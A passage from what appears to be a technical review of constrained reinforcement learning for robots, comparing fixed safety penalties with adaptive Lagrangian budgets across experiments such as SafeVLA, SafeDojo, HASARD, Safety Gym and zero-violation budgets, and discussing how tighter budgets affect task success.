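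Much of the budget method's low cost also depended on the training scenes. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in single rooms without the five hazards, its success on finding an object fell to 64.5% and its cost rose to 5.01, both worse than the fixed penalty's results. A robot that seldom encounters a hazard in training has little chance to learn to avoid it.

### Fixed coefficients within the same method

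FLaRe-RS differs from the budget method in more than its fixed coefficient. It trains on a single number that combines reward and cost, whereas the budget method estimates each action's effect on reward and cost separately. The budget method also divides each policy update by one plus the multiplier, which prevents a large multiplier from causing very large updates. These differences could account for part of the budget method's advantage.

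Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a closer comparison, keeping their own method but holding the multiplier fixed at several values. They report that the adaptive multiplier met the cost limit with a higher success rate than any fixed value that also met it. Success rates should be compared only among policies that meet the limit, since a policy that exceeds it isn't a valid solution however often it succeeds. This comparison is also a stronger test than the main table because the result doesn't depend on a single coefficient, which could be badly chosen.

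The result is somewhat surprising, because some fixed coefficient should produce the best policy within the budget when a robot can adjust its caution continuously and the trade-off is a smooth curve. The experiments may not have tested a value close enough to that coefficient. The path of training may also matter, as Tessler and colleagues argue. A neural network can settle into a poor policy early and never leave it, so a multiplier that starts near zero may lead to a better policy than using its final value from the start.

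Retraining the robot with the coefficient fixed at the multiplier's final value would help separate these explanations. If the new policy matched the old one, the multiplier would be useful mainly because it finds a good coefficient in one run. If the new policy did worse, the coefficient's changes during training would themselves matter.

### Training inside a world model

*SafeDojo* trains a VLA to control a robot arm, using a world model in place of a simulator for the reinforcement learning. It is a newer budget method, and most of its published results compare it with policies that have no safety term. Each round of training has five steps:

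1. Starting from one camera image and one instruction, the VLA makes 16 attempts at the task.
2. The world model predicts the video that each attempt would produce, eight steps at a time.
3. One network scores each predicted frame for task success, and the safety head estimates the probability of contact at each step.
4. The software measures how far each attempt's reward and cost lie above or below the average of the 16, in standard deviations. It makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its reward score exceeds the multiplier times its cost score.
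5. The software updates the multiplier as in the plain Lagrangian method, with a budget of 0.2.

Because of step 4, a multiplier of 0.3 means that an attempt whose cost is one standard deviation above average needs a reward 0.3 standard deviations above average to make up for it. The multiplier therefore isn't a fixed amount of reward per collision. This makes the method less sensitive to the units of reward and cost. But a group of 16 dangerous attempts can produce the same cost scores as a group of 16 fairly safe ones, so only the multiplier responds to the overall level of danger.

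The test tasks come from SafeLIBERO, in which a simulated arm moves bowls, food packets and other household objects around an obstacle. There are 16 tasks at each of two levels. The obstacle is near the target object in Level I and farther away, on the arm's path, in Level II. All the policies started from the same VLA, which had learned from collision-free demonstrations, and none trained on the Level II arrangement. The table omits a method that filters the robot's actions as it works.

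| Training | Level I task success | Level I safe success | Level II task success | Level II safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
| Simulator, reward only (PPO) | 54.1% | 39.9% | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Simulator, budget (Zhang and colleagues) | 54.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| World model, reward only (WMPO) | 60.6% | 44.9% | 55.8% | 46.1% |
| World model, reward only (WoVR) | 50.6% | 37.6% | 50.1% | 44.0% |
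| World model, budget (*SafeDojo*) | 64.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% | 49.6% |

Two pairs of rows show the effect of adding a budget most clearly. In the simulator, the budget raised safe success on Level I by 5 points over PPO and left task success almost unchanged. In the world model, it raised safe success by 8 points and task success by 4 points over WMPO. The second pair is less well matched because WMPO also differs from the budget method in other ways. On Level II, the two budget methods were practically equal. If there were 50 test episodes per task, or 800 per level, as the success rates suggest, *SafeDojo* had one more safe success than the method of Zhang and colleagues.

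Avoiding collisions did not reduce task success here because a collision often makes the task fail. The researchers explain that an arm taking a shortcut through an obstacle may get stuck, lose its grip or push the target object away. A budget is most likely to reduce task success when the dangerous route is also the more effective one, as in the two-route example.

The comparison also gave *SafeDojo* some advantages. *SafeDojo* and WMPO used a separate policy for each task, while WoVR had to learn four tasks with one policy. Every method got the same number of policy updates, but an update takes much more computation in some methods than in others. The table includes no policy trained with a fixed penalty, so it can't show whether a budget works better than a fixed penalty.

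### One task with the multiplier fixed

The researchers tested a fixed multiplier on one Level I task, in which the arm must move a bowl to a plate. The multiplier started at 0.3 in both versions, then adapted as usual in one and stayed at 0.3 in the other. The adaptive version had a task success rate of 60% and a safe success rate of 48%, compared with 68% and 46% for the fixed version.

The fixed version therefore completed the task more often, but the two versions had nearly the same rate of safe success. Twelve percent of the adaptive version's episodes ended in success with a collision, compared with 22% for the fixed version. A designer who cares only about safe success would have almost no reason to prefer either. One who thinks a collision is much worse than a failure might prefer the adaptive version, but would first need to know how often each version collided in failed episodes.

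Chance could explain all these differences. Even with 100 test episodes per version, two equally good policies would often differ by 8 points in task success, and a 2-point difference in safe success means very little. The result is not evidence for or against an adaptive multiplier.

The starting value had a much larger effect:

| Starting multiplier | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
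| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

All four versions were adaptive, so in a long enough run they should have ended with similar multipliers. The researchers attribute the differences to the short training, which lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates. With a step size of 0.05, a policy with a cost of 0.1 and a budget of 0.2 lowers the multiplier by 0.005 per update. After 20 updates, a multiplier that started at 0.3 would still be 0.2. In a run this short, the starting value acts much like a fixed coefficient and needs tuning in the same way.

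The researchers chose 0.2 for their main results after comparing four values on one of the 16 tasks in the main Level I test. The success rates reported for that task (74% and 58%) therefore come from the best of the four values. They tested the fixed version only at 0.3, so how it would have performed at 0.2 is unknown.

It is also unclear how much the budget influenced the final policy. At the chosen checkpoint, the predicted cost was 0.101, half of what the budget allowed. In the exact solution of a constrained problem, the multiplier is zero whenever the cost is below the budget. Either the multiplier had not yet fallen, or the policy avoided collisions because they interfered with the task. The 0.101 is also only the world model's prediction.

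### A fixed penalty in a video game

The most extensive results come from *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), which has six tasks built on the engine of the shooting game Doom, each with three levels of difficulty. The player sees small first-person images and must, for example, collect health items without picking up poison, climb down into a cave without a damaging fall, or hit moving targets with rockets without harming bystanders. The physics is crude and there is no robot, so the costs can't be used to predict real accidents. But a training run takes only about two hours, so it is practical to test many methods.

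They trained each method for 500 million steps and averaged five runs. One method, PPOCost, uses a fixed penalty by treating cost as negative reward. Budgets were 50 on three tasks and 5 on the others. The table gives reward, then cost, for six of the 18 combinations of task and level, using figures reprinted by Yu and colleagues. PPOCost's rewards are shown before the penalty is subtracted.

| Task and level | Budget | Reward only | Fixed penalty | Plain Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian |
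|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets, level 1 | 5 | 78.61, 41.06 | 68.71, 24.04 | 29.09, 5.61 | 43.27, 5.03 |
| Health items, level 1 | 5 | 50.78, 52.44 | 28.21, 6.75 | 36.37, 5.25 | 38.19, 4.90 |
| Health items, level 2 | 5 | 61.94, 62.22 | 0.01, 0.03 | 28.75, 5.72 | 32.92, 5.15 |
| Explosive barrels, level 3 | 5 | 49.36, 23.72 | 49.95, 19.79 | 19.27, 5.26 | 20.49, 4.87 |
| Cave descent, level 1 | 50 | 243.42, 475.62 | 237.72, 0.69 | 147.24, 44.96 | 231.53, 43.91 |
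| Carrying weapons, level 2 | 50 | 4.24, 99.59 | 7.59, 6.20 | 4.50, 53.50 | 5.50, 50.30 |

Of these three safety methods, the fixed penalty met the budget most often, in 11 of the 18 settings, compared with nine for the PID method and three for the plain Lagrangian. But the fixed penalty reached nearly five times the budget on the rocket task, while the PID method was never more than 5% over. The plain Lagrangian stayed within 15% of the budget except in one setting, where it reached almost double the budget.

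Policies trained with a fixed penalty either used less than a third of the budget or, in seven settings, exceeded it by at least 20%. Their costs were never close to the budget because nothing in their training depended on it. The health-item task shows how unpredictable the effect of a penalty can be. At level 1 the policy collected many items and went somewhat over budget. At level 2 it collected practically nothing, which avoids poison but fails the task.

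The PID method avoided this failure at level 2. At level 1, Tomilin and colleagues recorded where an agent trained with this method moved over the course of training. The agent first explored at random, then learned to collect items while mostly ignoring poison. As the multiplier took effect, it became cautious and moved around much less, and it finally learned to collect many items within the budget. This sequence fits the argument that a policy benefits from learning the task before the penalty becomes large.

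In the last two rows of the table, however, the fixed penalty beat both Lagrangian methods on reward and on cost. On the cave task it reached almost the same reward as a policy trained on reward alone, at a cost of less than 1. That cost was well within the budget, but the Lagrangian methods didn't find a policy this good. They don't favor reducing cost further once it is within the limit, and here the more cautious policy was better. SDLA, the later budget method of Yu and colleagues, earned more reward than the fixed penalty on both tasks while staying within budget. But their graphs use only three archived runs for each older method, compared with five new runs for SDLA.

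Tomilin and colleagues also trained the PID method on levels 1 and 2 before level 3, without increasing the total number of steps. Its level 3 reward rose from 6.65 to 18.82 on the health-item task and from 11.46 to 15.32 on the rocket task. Cost on the health-item task rose from 3.89 to 4.90, still within the budget, while cost on the rocket task stayed slightly above its budget. A better training schedule can evidently improve results as much as a better safety method, so a fair comparison has to train both methods on the same schedule. It is unknown whether training on easier levels first would also make the fixed penalty work.

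The level 1 experiments also tested the plain Lagrangian with higher and lower budgets. Tighter budgets gave lower rewards, although on some tasks the change in reward was out of proportion to the change in budget.

### Tuning and computing costs

Tessler and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and the *SafeDojo* researchers all proposed a budget method, so they had less reason to tune the penalty they compared it with. Tomilin and colleagues were presenting a benchmark, not a method of their own, and the fixed penalty sometimes won in their results. This is a reason to give more weight to comparisons that tried several fixed penalties, though it doesn't prove the other experiments were biased, because the tasks also differed.

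Budget methods also need tuning, so a fair experiment would give each approach the same number of training runs, repeat the best version of each several times, and test the final policies on tasks not used for tuning.

Such an experiment takes far more compute with a VLA than in a video game. Zhang and colleagues trained on eight high-end graphics processors, and policy training in *SafeDojo* used 32. Testing five coefficients with five repetitions each would take 25 training runs per task for the fixed penalty alone. This helps explain why the experiments on VLAs tried so few coefficients. It also strengthens the practical case for budgets, but an adaptive multiplier saves training runs only if its settings carry over between tasks. RCPO's settings carried over fairly well to five of its six robots, while the starting multiplier in *SafeDojo* needed tuning even on a single task.

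## Simulation experiments that tighten the budget

Most comparisons of penalties and budgets use one budget per task, so they can't show how much a stricter budget would reduce task success. To measure that, researchers train the same robot under several budgets. Theory predicts how much task success an ideal robot would lose under each budget, but trained robots sometimes lose far more because training gets harder as the budget shrinks.

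### The best return at each budget

Suppose a delivery robot has three routes. The slow route earns a reward of 6 and causes no collisions, the middle route earns 9 and averages half a collision per trip, and the fast route earns 10 and causes one collision per trip. The robot can use different routes on different trips, as in the two-route problem.

| Budget | Best plan | Return | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
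| 1 | always fast | 10 | 0 to 2 |
| 0.75 | half fast, half middle | 9.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | always middle | 9 | 2 to 6 |
| 0.25 | half middle, half slow | 7.5 | 6 |
| 0 | always slow | 6 | 6 or more |

Tightening the budget from 1 to 0.5 lowers return by 1 point, while tightening it from 0.5 to 0 lowers it by 3. The robot starts with the change that gives up the least return per collision avoided. Replacing a fast trip with a middle one avoids half a collision and lowers return by 1 point. Once no fast trips remain, the robot can avoid another half collision only by replacing a middle trip with a slow one, which lowers return by 3 points.

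The same pattern holds for any CMDP that meets the conditions of the zero-gap theorem. Paternain and colleagues' proof of the theorem shows that the best return is a concave function of the budget, so each cut in the budget lowers the best return by at least as much as an earlier cut of the same size.

The slope of the curve is the Lagrange multiplier. Between budgets of 0.5 and 1, the best return rises by 2 points per permitted collision, so the multiplier is 2. Below 0.5 it is 6. A designer can therefore use the final multiplier to estimate how much return a tighter budget would lose. At a multiplier of 6, permitting 0.1 fewer collisions lowers the best return by 0.6 points. For larger cuts, the estimate is only a minimum. For example, the multiplier at a budget of 0.75 is 2, which predicts a loss of 1 point if the budget is cut to 0.25, but the actual loss is 2 points.

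The reward lost per unit of budget removed can also rise without limit as the budget tightens. If the robot adjusts its clearance continuously and can earn at most 6 + 4√c points with c collisions, the slope is 2/√c, which is 4 at a budget of 0.25, 20 at a budget of 0.01, and has no finite value at zero. Cutting the budget from 1 to 0.25 lowers the maximum reward by 2 points, and cutting it from 0.25 to zero lowers it by another 2.

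A fall along this curve is a true loss, which no training method can avoid. The curve never rises as the budget tightens, because any policy that meets a tight budget also meets a looser one. A trained policy can also end up below the curve because training didn't find the best policy, which is a training failure. A better algorithm or a longer run may fix a training failure, but a designer facing a true loss has to accept it, relax the budget, or change the robot or its surroundings.

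Training failures are hard to predict from theory. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that return and cost are not concave in the policy, even though the duality gap is zero. They still conclude that a constrained problem is no harder than an unconstrained one, apart from "the relatively simple task of finding optimal dual variables" (the right multipliers). Finding these multipliers has proved difficult at tight budgets.

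### Three budgets for a household robot

Zhang and colleagues trained their VLA on the object-finding task with three budgets, set at 50%, 20% and 10% of 11.6 violations per episode. The policy trained for task reward alone had settled at 11.6. The table includes that policy, which averaged slightly more than 11.6 violations in testing.

| Budget | Violations allowed | Violations measured | Task success rate |
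|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 12.356 | 82.2% |
| 50% | 5.8 | 5.909 | 86.8% |
| 20% | 2.3 | 1.854 | 86.5% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.162 | 82.2% |

Measured costs stayed close to the budgets, exceeding the loosest by about 2% and the strictest by less than 1%. Tightening the budget from 50% to 20% prevented 4.1 violations per episode and lowered success by 0.3 points. Tightening it further to 10% prevented another 0.7 violations and lowered success by another 4.3 points. The success lost per prevented violation therefore rose from less than 0.1 points to about 6, as expected from a concave curve. Zhang and colleagues say that the 10% budget might slightly reduce success and that 20% offers a balance.

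But the evidence for this bend is weak. If each test had about 190 episodes, two equally good policies would differ by 4.3 points or more by chance about a quarter of the time. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 1,100 test episodes per policy. The stricter budget may also have needed a longer training run. The strictest budget still allows more than one violation per episode, so the experiment did not test budgets near zero, where theory predicts that tightening reduces task success the most.

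The sweep helps explain the fixed penalty's poor result on the same task, which was 75.0% success at a cost of 4.755. A team that used the policy with the 50% budget in 72% of episodes and the one with the 20% budget in the rest would get about the same cost as the fixed penalty, but a success rate of 86.7%, nearly 12 points higher. An early version of the paper gives the penalty coefficient as 1, but the later list of training settings omits it.

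This gap apparently comes from a training failure, because a badly chosen coefficient can't explain it. In theory, every positive coefficient leads to some point on the curve of best returns, and a bad choice only leads to the wrong point. The policy trained with a fixed penalty seems to have ended well below the curve. This argument assumes that success, the measure used here, rises and falls with return. The fixed coefficient may not have caused the failure, because the two methods also differ in how they estimate the effects of each action.

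### Why a budget can raise success

The policy with no budget succeeded less often than the policies with the 50% and 20% budgets. This could not happen if all the policies were optimal, because a policy with no budget can do anything that a policy with a budget can. The difference is small enough to be chance. If it is real, training on reward alone must have failed to find the best policy.

If the gain is real, one reason may be that collisions also spoil the task, as *SafeDojo* suggests for its robot arm. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between cost and success for a baseline policy trained without a budget, so episodes with more violations were more likely to fail. Differences in cost accounted for about 15% of the variation in success.

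Failures can cause collisions, so the correlation doesn't prove that collisions cause failures. An episode ends when the robot succeeds, so a robot that can't find the object keeps moving until time runs out and has more chances to hit something. A stuck robot also adds a violation at every step, so a few such episodes could produce much of the correlation. Counting only the violations in, say, the first 50 steps of each episode would remove the effect of episode length.

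Policies that fail about equally often can also differ widely in cost. On the fetching task, three versions of SPOC, the imitation-trained VLA, had success rates of 14%, 14% and 13.5%, but their costs, which count violations, were 14.0, 32.4 and 41.4. Most violations on this task were collisions involving the robot itself. For the policy trained on reward alone, 41.4 of the 43.4 violations per episode were such collisions, and the other 2.0 were disturbed objects.

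If collisions do cause failures, a robot trained on reward alone should eventually learn to avoid the harmful ones, but it may learn slowly. A collision at step 50 may reduce reward only when the episode ends hundreds of steps later, and the software then has to work out which earlier action was responsible. A cost marks the collision at the step where it happens. If this explanation is right, a moderate budget raises success by removing collisions that were causing failures. A stricter budget also rules out quick but somewhat risky routes, and success begins to fall. The four success rates in the sweep fit this pattern but are too imprecise to confirm it.

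### A robot hand inside a cylinder

Tighter limits can lengthen training even when they barely affect the final success rate. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023) trained a simulated robot hand with 24 joints to pick up a ball from a table and carry it to a target. They trained it first on 25 human demonstrations recorded with a sensor glove, and then with CPO.

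The safety rule required the hand, as it approached the ball, to stay inside an imaginary cylinder around the straight line from its starting position to the ball. Each violation added 0.01 to the cost. Jain and colleagues tightened this rule in two ways. In one experiment they kept the cylinder's radius at 0.05 and lowered the cost limit from 0.5 to 0.25 and then 0.1, or roughly 50, 25 and 10 violations per episode. In another they kept the limit at 0.25 and reduced the radius from 0.15 to 0.05 and then 0.03.

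Both changes increased the number of training samples the hand needed, and the increase was large with the smallest radius. CPO kept the average cost at the chosen limit for most of the training run, so the main drawback of a stricter limit was longer training.

They also compared CPO with TRPO, the algorithm it is based on, at three radii and a cost limit of 0.25. One version of TRPO ignored the cylinder, and another subtracted the cost from the reward as a fixed penalty. All the final policies succeeded at least 95% of the time, and CPO had fewer violations over 500 test episodes than either version of TRPO. CPO needed more samples at every radius, although the abstract describes the number as similar to what training without the constraint needs.

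With a limit of 0.25, success was at least 95% even with the smallest cylinder, so the limit can have lowered it by at most 5 percentage points. The researchers don't give final success rates for the different cost limits, so we can't tell how much the limit of 0.1 reduced success. The task also made the budget easy to meet, because the shortest path to the ball stays inside the cylinder and a hand that has learned to aim gains little by leaving it.

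A third experiment isolates a training effect. Jain and colleagues raised the cost of each violation and the limit in proportion. A cost of 0.1 with a limit of 2.5 permits 25 violations, as does a cost of 10 with a limit of 250. Both settings permit the same policies, so the best achievable return is the same. But training took longer with the larger numbers, perhaps because the network that predicts future cost had to learn much larger values. A team that stopped every run after the same number of samples could mistake this slower training for a loss of return caused by the safety limit.

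A rule can also be too strict, whatever the budget. At first, this one also required the hand to stay between its starting point and the ball, measured along the line between them. The hand couldn't learn to grasp the ball under that rule, so the researchers let it go 10% beyond each end. It is unclear whether the original rule limited what any policy could achieve or training just failed. A hand may have to reach slightly past a ball to close around it, in which case every grasp would have broken the original rule and used part of the budget, whatever the algorithm.

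### Safety Gym at a budget of 25

Safety Gym gave researchers a common set of tasks for such experiments, but most have tested only the usual budget of 25, which gives one point on each task's curve. Ray and colleagues proposed six of its tasks as a standard set and suggested dividing each method's return and cost by those of PPO trained without a safety term.

The same method can give different combinations of safety and reward even at a single budget. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) trained robots on the six tasks using only small camera images. Their method, Safe SLAC, learns to summarise what the robot has seen so far, predicts reward and cost from that summary, and then trains the policy with a Lagrange multiplier.

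Safe SLAC met the budget on nearly all the tasks. The exception was a four-legged robot that had to reach a series of goals. With Safe SLAC, this robot earned much more reward than with any competing method but slightly exceeded the budget. When Hogewind and colleagues tripled the multiplier's step size for this robot, its cost and reward both fell substantially. Part of the reward loss was necessary to get back within the budget. But the step size isn't part of the constrained problem, and with perfect training it would not affect the final policy. Two teams using the same budget can therefore report different reward losses because they used different step sizes.

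A method can also lose reward by using less than its full budget. Hogewind and colleagues compared Safe SLAC with LAMBDA, an earlier method that learns several possible models of the environment and trains on the highest cost that any of them predicts. This keeps LAMBDA's cost below the budget. On a navigation task with many hazards, LAMBDA's reward stopped rising before a million training steps. Safe SLAC's reward was slightly lower at that point, but it matched LAMBDA's after about 40% more steps and kept rising as Safe SLAC used more of the permitted cost.

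Overestimating costs has the same effect as tightening the budget. If the three-route robot has a budget of 0.5 but its software predicts twice as many collisions as will happen, the robot acts as though its budget were 0.25 and earns a return of 7.5 instead of 9. An experimenter who plots return against the written budget would wrongly attribute this loss to the limit of 0.5, which allows a return of 9. Plotting return against measured cost avoids this mistake.

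The curve also depends on the robot's sensors, as shown by the one task of the six in which the robot has to push a box to a goal. Both camera-based methods stayed within budget but made little progress, while methods that used distance sensors earned much more reward. Hogewind and colleagues suggest that the box blocks the camera's view while the robot is pushing it. A robot that can't see hazards has to give up more task success to avoid them, even if its training is perfect.

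### From 25 to zero

In an early version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues stated the aim of VLA training as zero violations in every episode. They considered this impossible to train for directly, so they relaxed it to a budget on the average across episodes. Yang and colleagues kept the stricter aim in Safety Gym, using a budget of zero instead of the usual 25 on six box-pushing tasks that covered four kinds of simulated robot and two levels of difficulty.

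They compared existing constrained methods with one of their own, which separates the task from the safety rule:

1. A policy trained for reward alone chooses a nearby position for the robot to move to.
2. A planner computes a smooth path to that position that keeps a set distance from every obstacle.
3. A controller, trained in a space without obstacles, moves the robot along the path.

Each method had four training runs, and each final policy ran for 50 test episodes. The table gives the task success rate and then the average number of steps in violation. It omits two other methods, which succeeded in at most 5% of episodes on every task.

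| Robot and level | Planner | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, level 1 | 55%, 0.00 | 11%, 28.00 | 1%, 1.41 | 5%, 0.00 |
| Point, level 1 | 84%, 0.00 | 77%, 5.04 | 0%, 8.34 | 8%, 1.39 |
| Car, level 1 | 88%, 0.00 | 83%, 14.44 | 2%, 2.28 | 11%, 3.64 |
| Ant, level 1 | 79%, 0.48 | 2%, 9.35 | 0%, 0.00 | 0%, 0.00 |
| Point, level 2 | 57%, 0.00 | 40%, 27.40 | 3%, 4.81 | 2%, 4.73 |
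| Car, level 2 | 58%, 0.25 | 38%, 41.58 | 1%, 54.02 | 0%, 7.28 |

The two Lagrangian methods almost never completed the task, and on most tasks they also exceeded the budget. On four of the six tasks, the planner succeeded in 55% to 88% of episodes with no measured violations, so good policies existed within a budget of zero, but Lagrangian training didn't find them. Yang and colleagues attribute the Lagrangian methods' poor results to unstable training.

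The planner's results also limit how large the true loss can be. No policy can succeed in more than 100% of episodes, so for an ideal robot, tightening the budget from 25 to zero can't lower success by more than 12 percentage points on the Car robot's level 1 task or 16 on the Point robot's. The limit is higher on the other tasks, at 45 points for the Mass robot. The actual loss could be anywhere below these limits, because the published results don't include the same methods trained with a budget of 25.

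Part of the planner's own shortfall in reward under a zero budget came from its sensors, which report obstacle positions with some error. When the researchers gave the planner the exact positions in a separate test, the Mass robot's reward rose from 4.31 to 10.00, still with no violations. The Car robot's reward rose from 4.57 to 5.33, and the Point robot's hardly changed.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because the planner had built-in knowledge of which objects to avoid and assumed that they don't move. The other methods had to learn from costs what counts as an obstacle. The planner also took an average of 0.083 seconds per decision, about 500 times as long as the neural networks. These differences matter when choosing a method for a robot, but the planner's results still prove that good policies existed.

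CPO failed in a different way. It succeeded in 77% and 83% of episodes on two tasks, close to the planner, but averaged 5 and 14 steps in violation per episode. Both policies would have counted as safe under the usual budget of 25, but neither meets a budget of zero.

### Why Lagrangian training struggles near zero

When the budget d is zero, the multiplier in the plain Lagrangian method can rise but never fall, because each update adds K(C − d), which can't be negative.

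Suppose an untrained robot spends 20 steps per episode in violation, and the step size K is 0.05. With a budget of 25, the robot is within its limit, so a multiplier that starts at zero stays there. With a budget of zero, the multiplier rises by 1 each round and reaches 100 after 100 rounds. It can't fall after that, however careful the robot becomes, even if a multiplier of 6 would have been enough. A robot that hasn't yet learned to push the box earns little by moving, so with a penalty this large it does best by standing still. On the Ant task, both Lagrangian methods had no successes and no violations, the same scores as a robot that does nothing.

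Small budgets above zero cause a milder version of the same problem, since the multiplier can fall by at most K times the budget d per round. With K at 0.05, the multiplier takes at least 80 rounds to fall from 100 to zero if the budget is 25, and at least 800 if the budget is 2.5. The CSPO experiments lasted 500 rounds. PID control doesn't solve the problem when the budget is zero, because the running total in its integral term can't fall either.

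The zero-gap theorem does not cover a budget of zero, because it assumes that some policy stays strictly within the budget, and no policy can have fewer than zero violations. For the three-route robot, any multiplier of 6 or more still works at zero. No multiplier works for the robot that adjusts its clearance continuously, so training would have to keep raising the multiplier to bring violations closer to zero.

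An excessive multiplier can't explain every failure in the zero-budget experiment. On the Car robot's level 2 task, the PPO-Lagrangian policies averaged 54 steps in violation and succeeded in 1% of episodes, so the robot was not standing still. Errors in predicted costs are another likely cause. Yang and colleagues note that underestimating costs leads to unsafe policies, while overestimating them leads to timid exploration and poor task performance.

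Hogewind and colleagues met this problem while developing Safe SLAC. They first adjusted the multiplier using a neural network's predictions of future cost, but the predictions were too biased for the robot to learn a safe policy, and standard corrections for such bias didn't help. They then used the actual cost of each training episode instead, which worked well if the multiplier changed slowly enough. The policy still relied on the network to evaluate individual actions, so it remained exposed to the bias.

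*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) describes how such errors can affect a diffusion policy, which produces each action by starting from random numbers and refining them step by step. The predicted reward and cost guide each refinement. If the cost predictions are wrong, the multiplier can fluctuate or drift and guide the policy towards the wrong actions. If the multiplier is too small, the policy keeps choosing actions with high reward and high cost. The researchers argue that repeated refinement can amplify the error.

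The same prediction error matters more when the budget is small. If a network underestimates cost by 2 steps per episode, a robot with a budget of 25 ends up at about 27, which is 8% over. With a budget of 2, the robot ends up at about 4, which is double the budget. Errors often shrink as costs fall, but violations also become rarer, so each batch of training episodes contains fewer examples for the network to learn from.

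A shorter task doesn't necessarily make training easier. Yang and colleagues tried replacing their planner with a policy trained by PPO-Lagrangian to reach nearby positions without hitting anything. The policy didn't learn to be safe, and its cost stayed above zero throughout training. For the Mass robot, the combined system received a reward of 14.62, compared with 4.31 for the planner, but was in violation for 40 steps per episode.

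The planner also uses multipliers, but it adjusts them to find a safe path rather than to train a policy. During training, the researchers kept the multipliers fixed to save computing time and encourage exploration, and the robot sometimes broke the safety rule. In testing, the planner adjusted them for each path, and violations fell. Here an adjustable multiplier worked with a limit of zero, but on a much smaller problem where the planner knew roughly where the obstacles were.

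### Policies that take the budget as an input

Training a separate policy for each budget takes a lot of computation, and random variation between training runs can hide small differences between budgets. A network that receives the budget as an input can act on any budget in the range it was trained on, so a single training run can produce a whole curve of task success against budget. The three-route robot, for example, would learn to take the slow route when the input is 0, the middle route when it is 0.5 and the fast route when it is 1.

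*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to policies that keep learning after training. In algorithm distillation, a network learns to imitate how another learning algorithm improves over many episodes. It can then improve at a new task by using its record of recent episodes, without changing its parameters. The policy also receives its remaining budget, which falls whenever it incurs a cost. The budgets go up to 15 in a simple navigation task called DarkRoom and in tasks with a speed limit, and up to 50 in two Safety Gym tasks, PointGoal and CarGoal.

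Training on a range of budgets matters because a single starting budget exposes the policy to only a few values of the remaining budget. If every episode starts with a budget of 15 and each violation subtracts 5, the policy only receives the values 15, 10, 5 and 0. Its behaviour at a remaining budget of 12 depends on how well the network generalises from those values.

The researchers also explored the trade-off with fixed multipliers. They tried eight values between 0.3 and 1,000 and looked for the largest that kept the average return above 75% of its level without a penalty. In CarGoal, all eight values reduced return by at least a quarter, so the researchers used 0.3, which came closest to the threshold. In theory a small enough penalty has almost no effect on return, so either the suitable values were below 0.3 or the penalty disrupted training.

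To choose a fixed multiplier for comparison, the researchers considered only values whose return was not clearly lower than with no penalty, then picked the one with the fewest violations. This rule keeps the choice on the flat part of the curve, where added safety brings no measurable loss of return. The amount of safety gained this way depends partly on the precision of the experiment, because with few training runs, a real loss of return may not be clear enough to exclude a value.

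One method in the paper, A-Lag, adjusts its multiplier from episode to episode. On average, the multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of its permitted maximum. It reached this peak within three episodes on most tasks and around the tenth episode in DarkRoom, then declined slowly. The penalty was therefore largest while the robot was still new to the task. Because the budgets were above zero, the multiplier could fall as the robot improved.

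The success curve of a budget-conditioned policy needs checking against the costs the robot actually incurs, because the network can learn to ignore its budget input. Its success rate would then be the same at every requested budget, which could be mistaken for evidence that tighter budgets don't reduce success. Plotting measured cost against the requested budget would reveal the mistake, because the cost would be flat too.

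The curve also depends on whether training limits the average cost or, as in Sauté RL, the cost of every episode. With single trips and a budget of 0.25, the three-route robot can earn 7.5 under a limit on the average but only 6 under a limit on every episode.

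## Experiments that compare average budgets with safety rules for every step

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, make two objections to SafeVLA, the average-budget method of Zhang and colleagues. A budget on the average permits rare episodes with severe violations, and the penalty that enforces it may make a robot cautious even where there is nothing to hit. *ShieldVLA* instead trains a policy according to whether the robot can still stay safe from where it is. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, leave the trained policy unchanged and correct its actions while it runs.

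The first objection follows from how averages work. The second is less certain, because a Lagrange multiplier affects a choice only if the available actions differ in expected future cost. In the middle of an empty room they hardly differ, so even a large multiplier should not change the choice. In practice, though, cost estimates are noisy, and a large multiplier magnifies the noise. SafeVLA also divides each policy update by one plus the multiplier, so a multiplier of 4 cuts reward to a fifth of its usual weight, and the robot may learn its task more slowly even in safe places. But SafeVLA completed at least as many tasks as a policy trained on reward alone, so it can't have been very cautious overall.

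### SafeVLA's worst episodes and impossible tasks

Zhang and colleagues plotted the total cost of each test episode. No SafeVLA episode had a total above 10, and its highest total was 1/35 of the highest for FLaRe, the policy trained for task reward alone. FLaRe's worst episode could therefore have had as many as 350 violations, perhaps from a robot pushing against the same obstacle for hundreds of steps. Even a budget on the average discourages such episodes, because one episode with 350 violations in a test of 190 adds 1.8 to the average, which is most of a budget of 2.3.

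This test is too small to rule out rare disasters. If it had about 190 episodes and none had a cost above 10, the true share of episodes with a cost above 10 could still be as high as 1.6%. The result also doesn't seem to apply to fetching. Tayal and Nambi found that SafeVLA fetched the object without a violation in 34% of episodes, and that its average cost over all episodes was 8.98. The other 66% must have averaged at least 13.6 violations, so some of them had a cost above 10.

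In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave the robots new goals and unfamiliar instructions, which reduced success to almost zero. FLaRe averaged 71.68 violations per episode, SPOC (the policy trained only by imitation) averaged 14.63, and SafeVLA averaged 2.20. FLaRe kept colliding without getting any closer to its goal. SafeVLA explored cautiously for a while and then often stopped moving. It had few violations partly because it stopped, which is sensible when a task is impossible.

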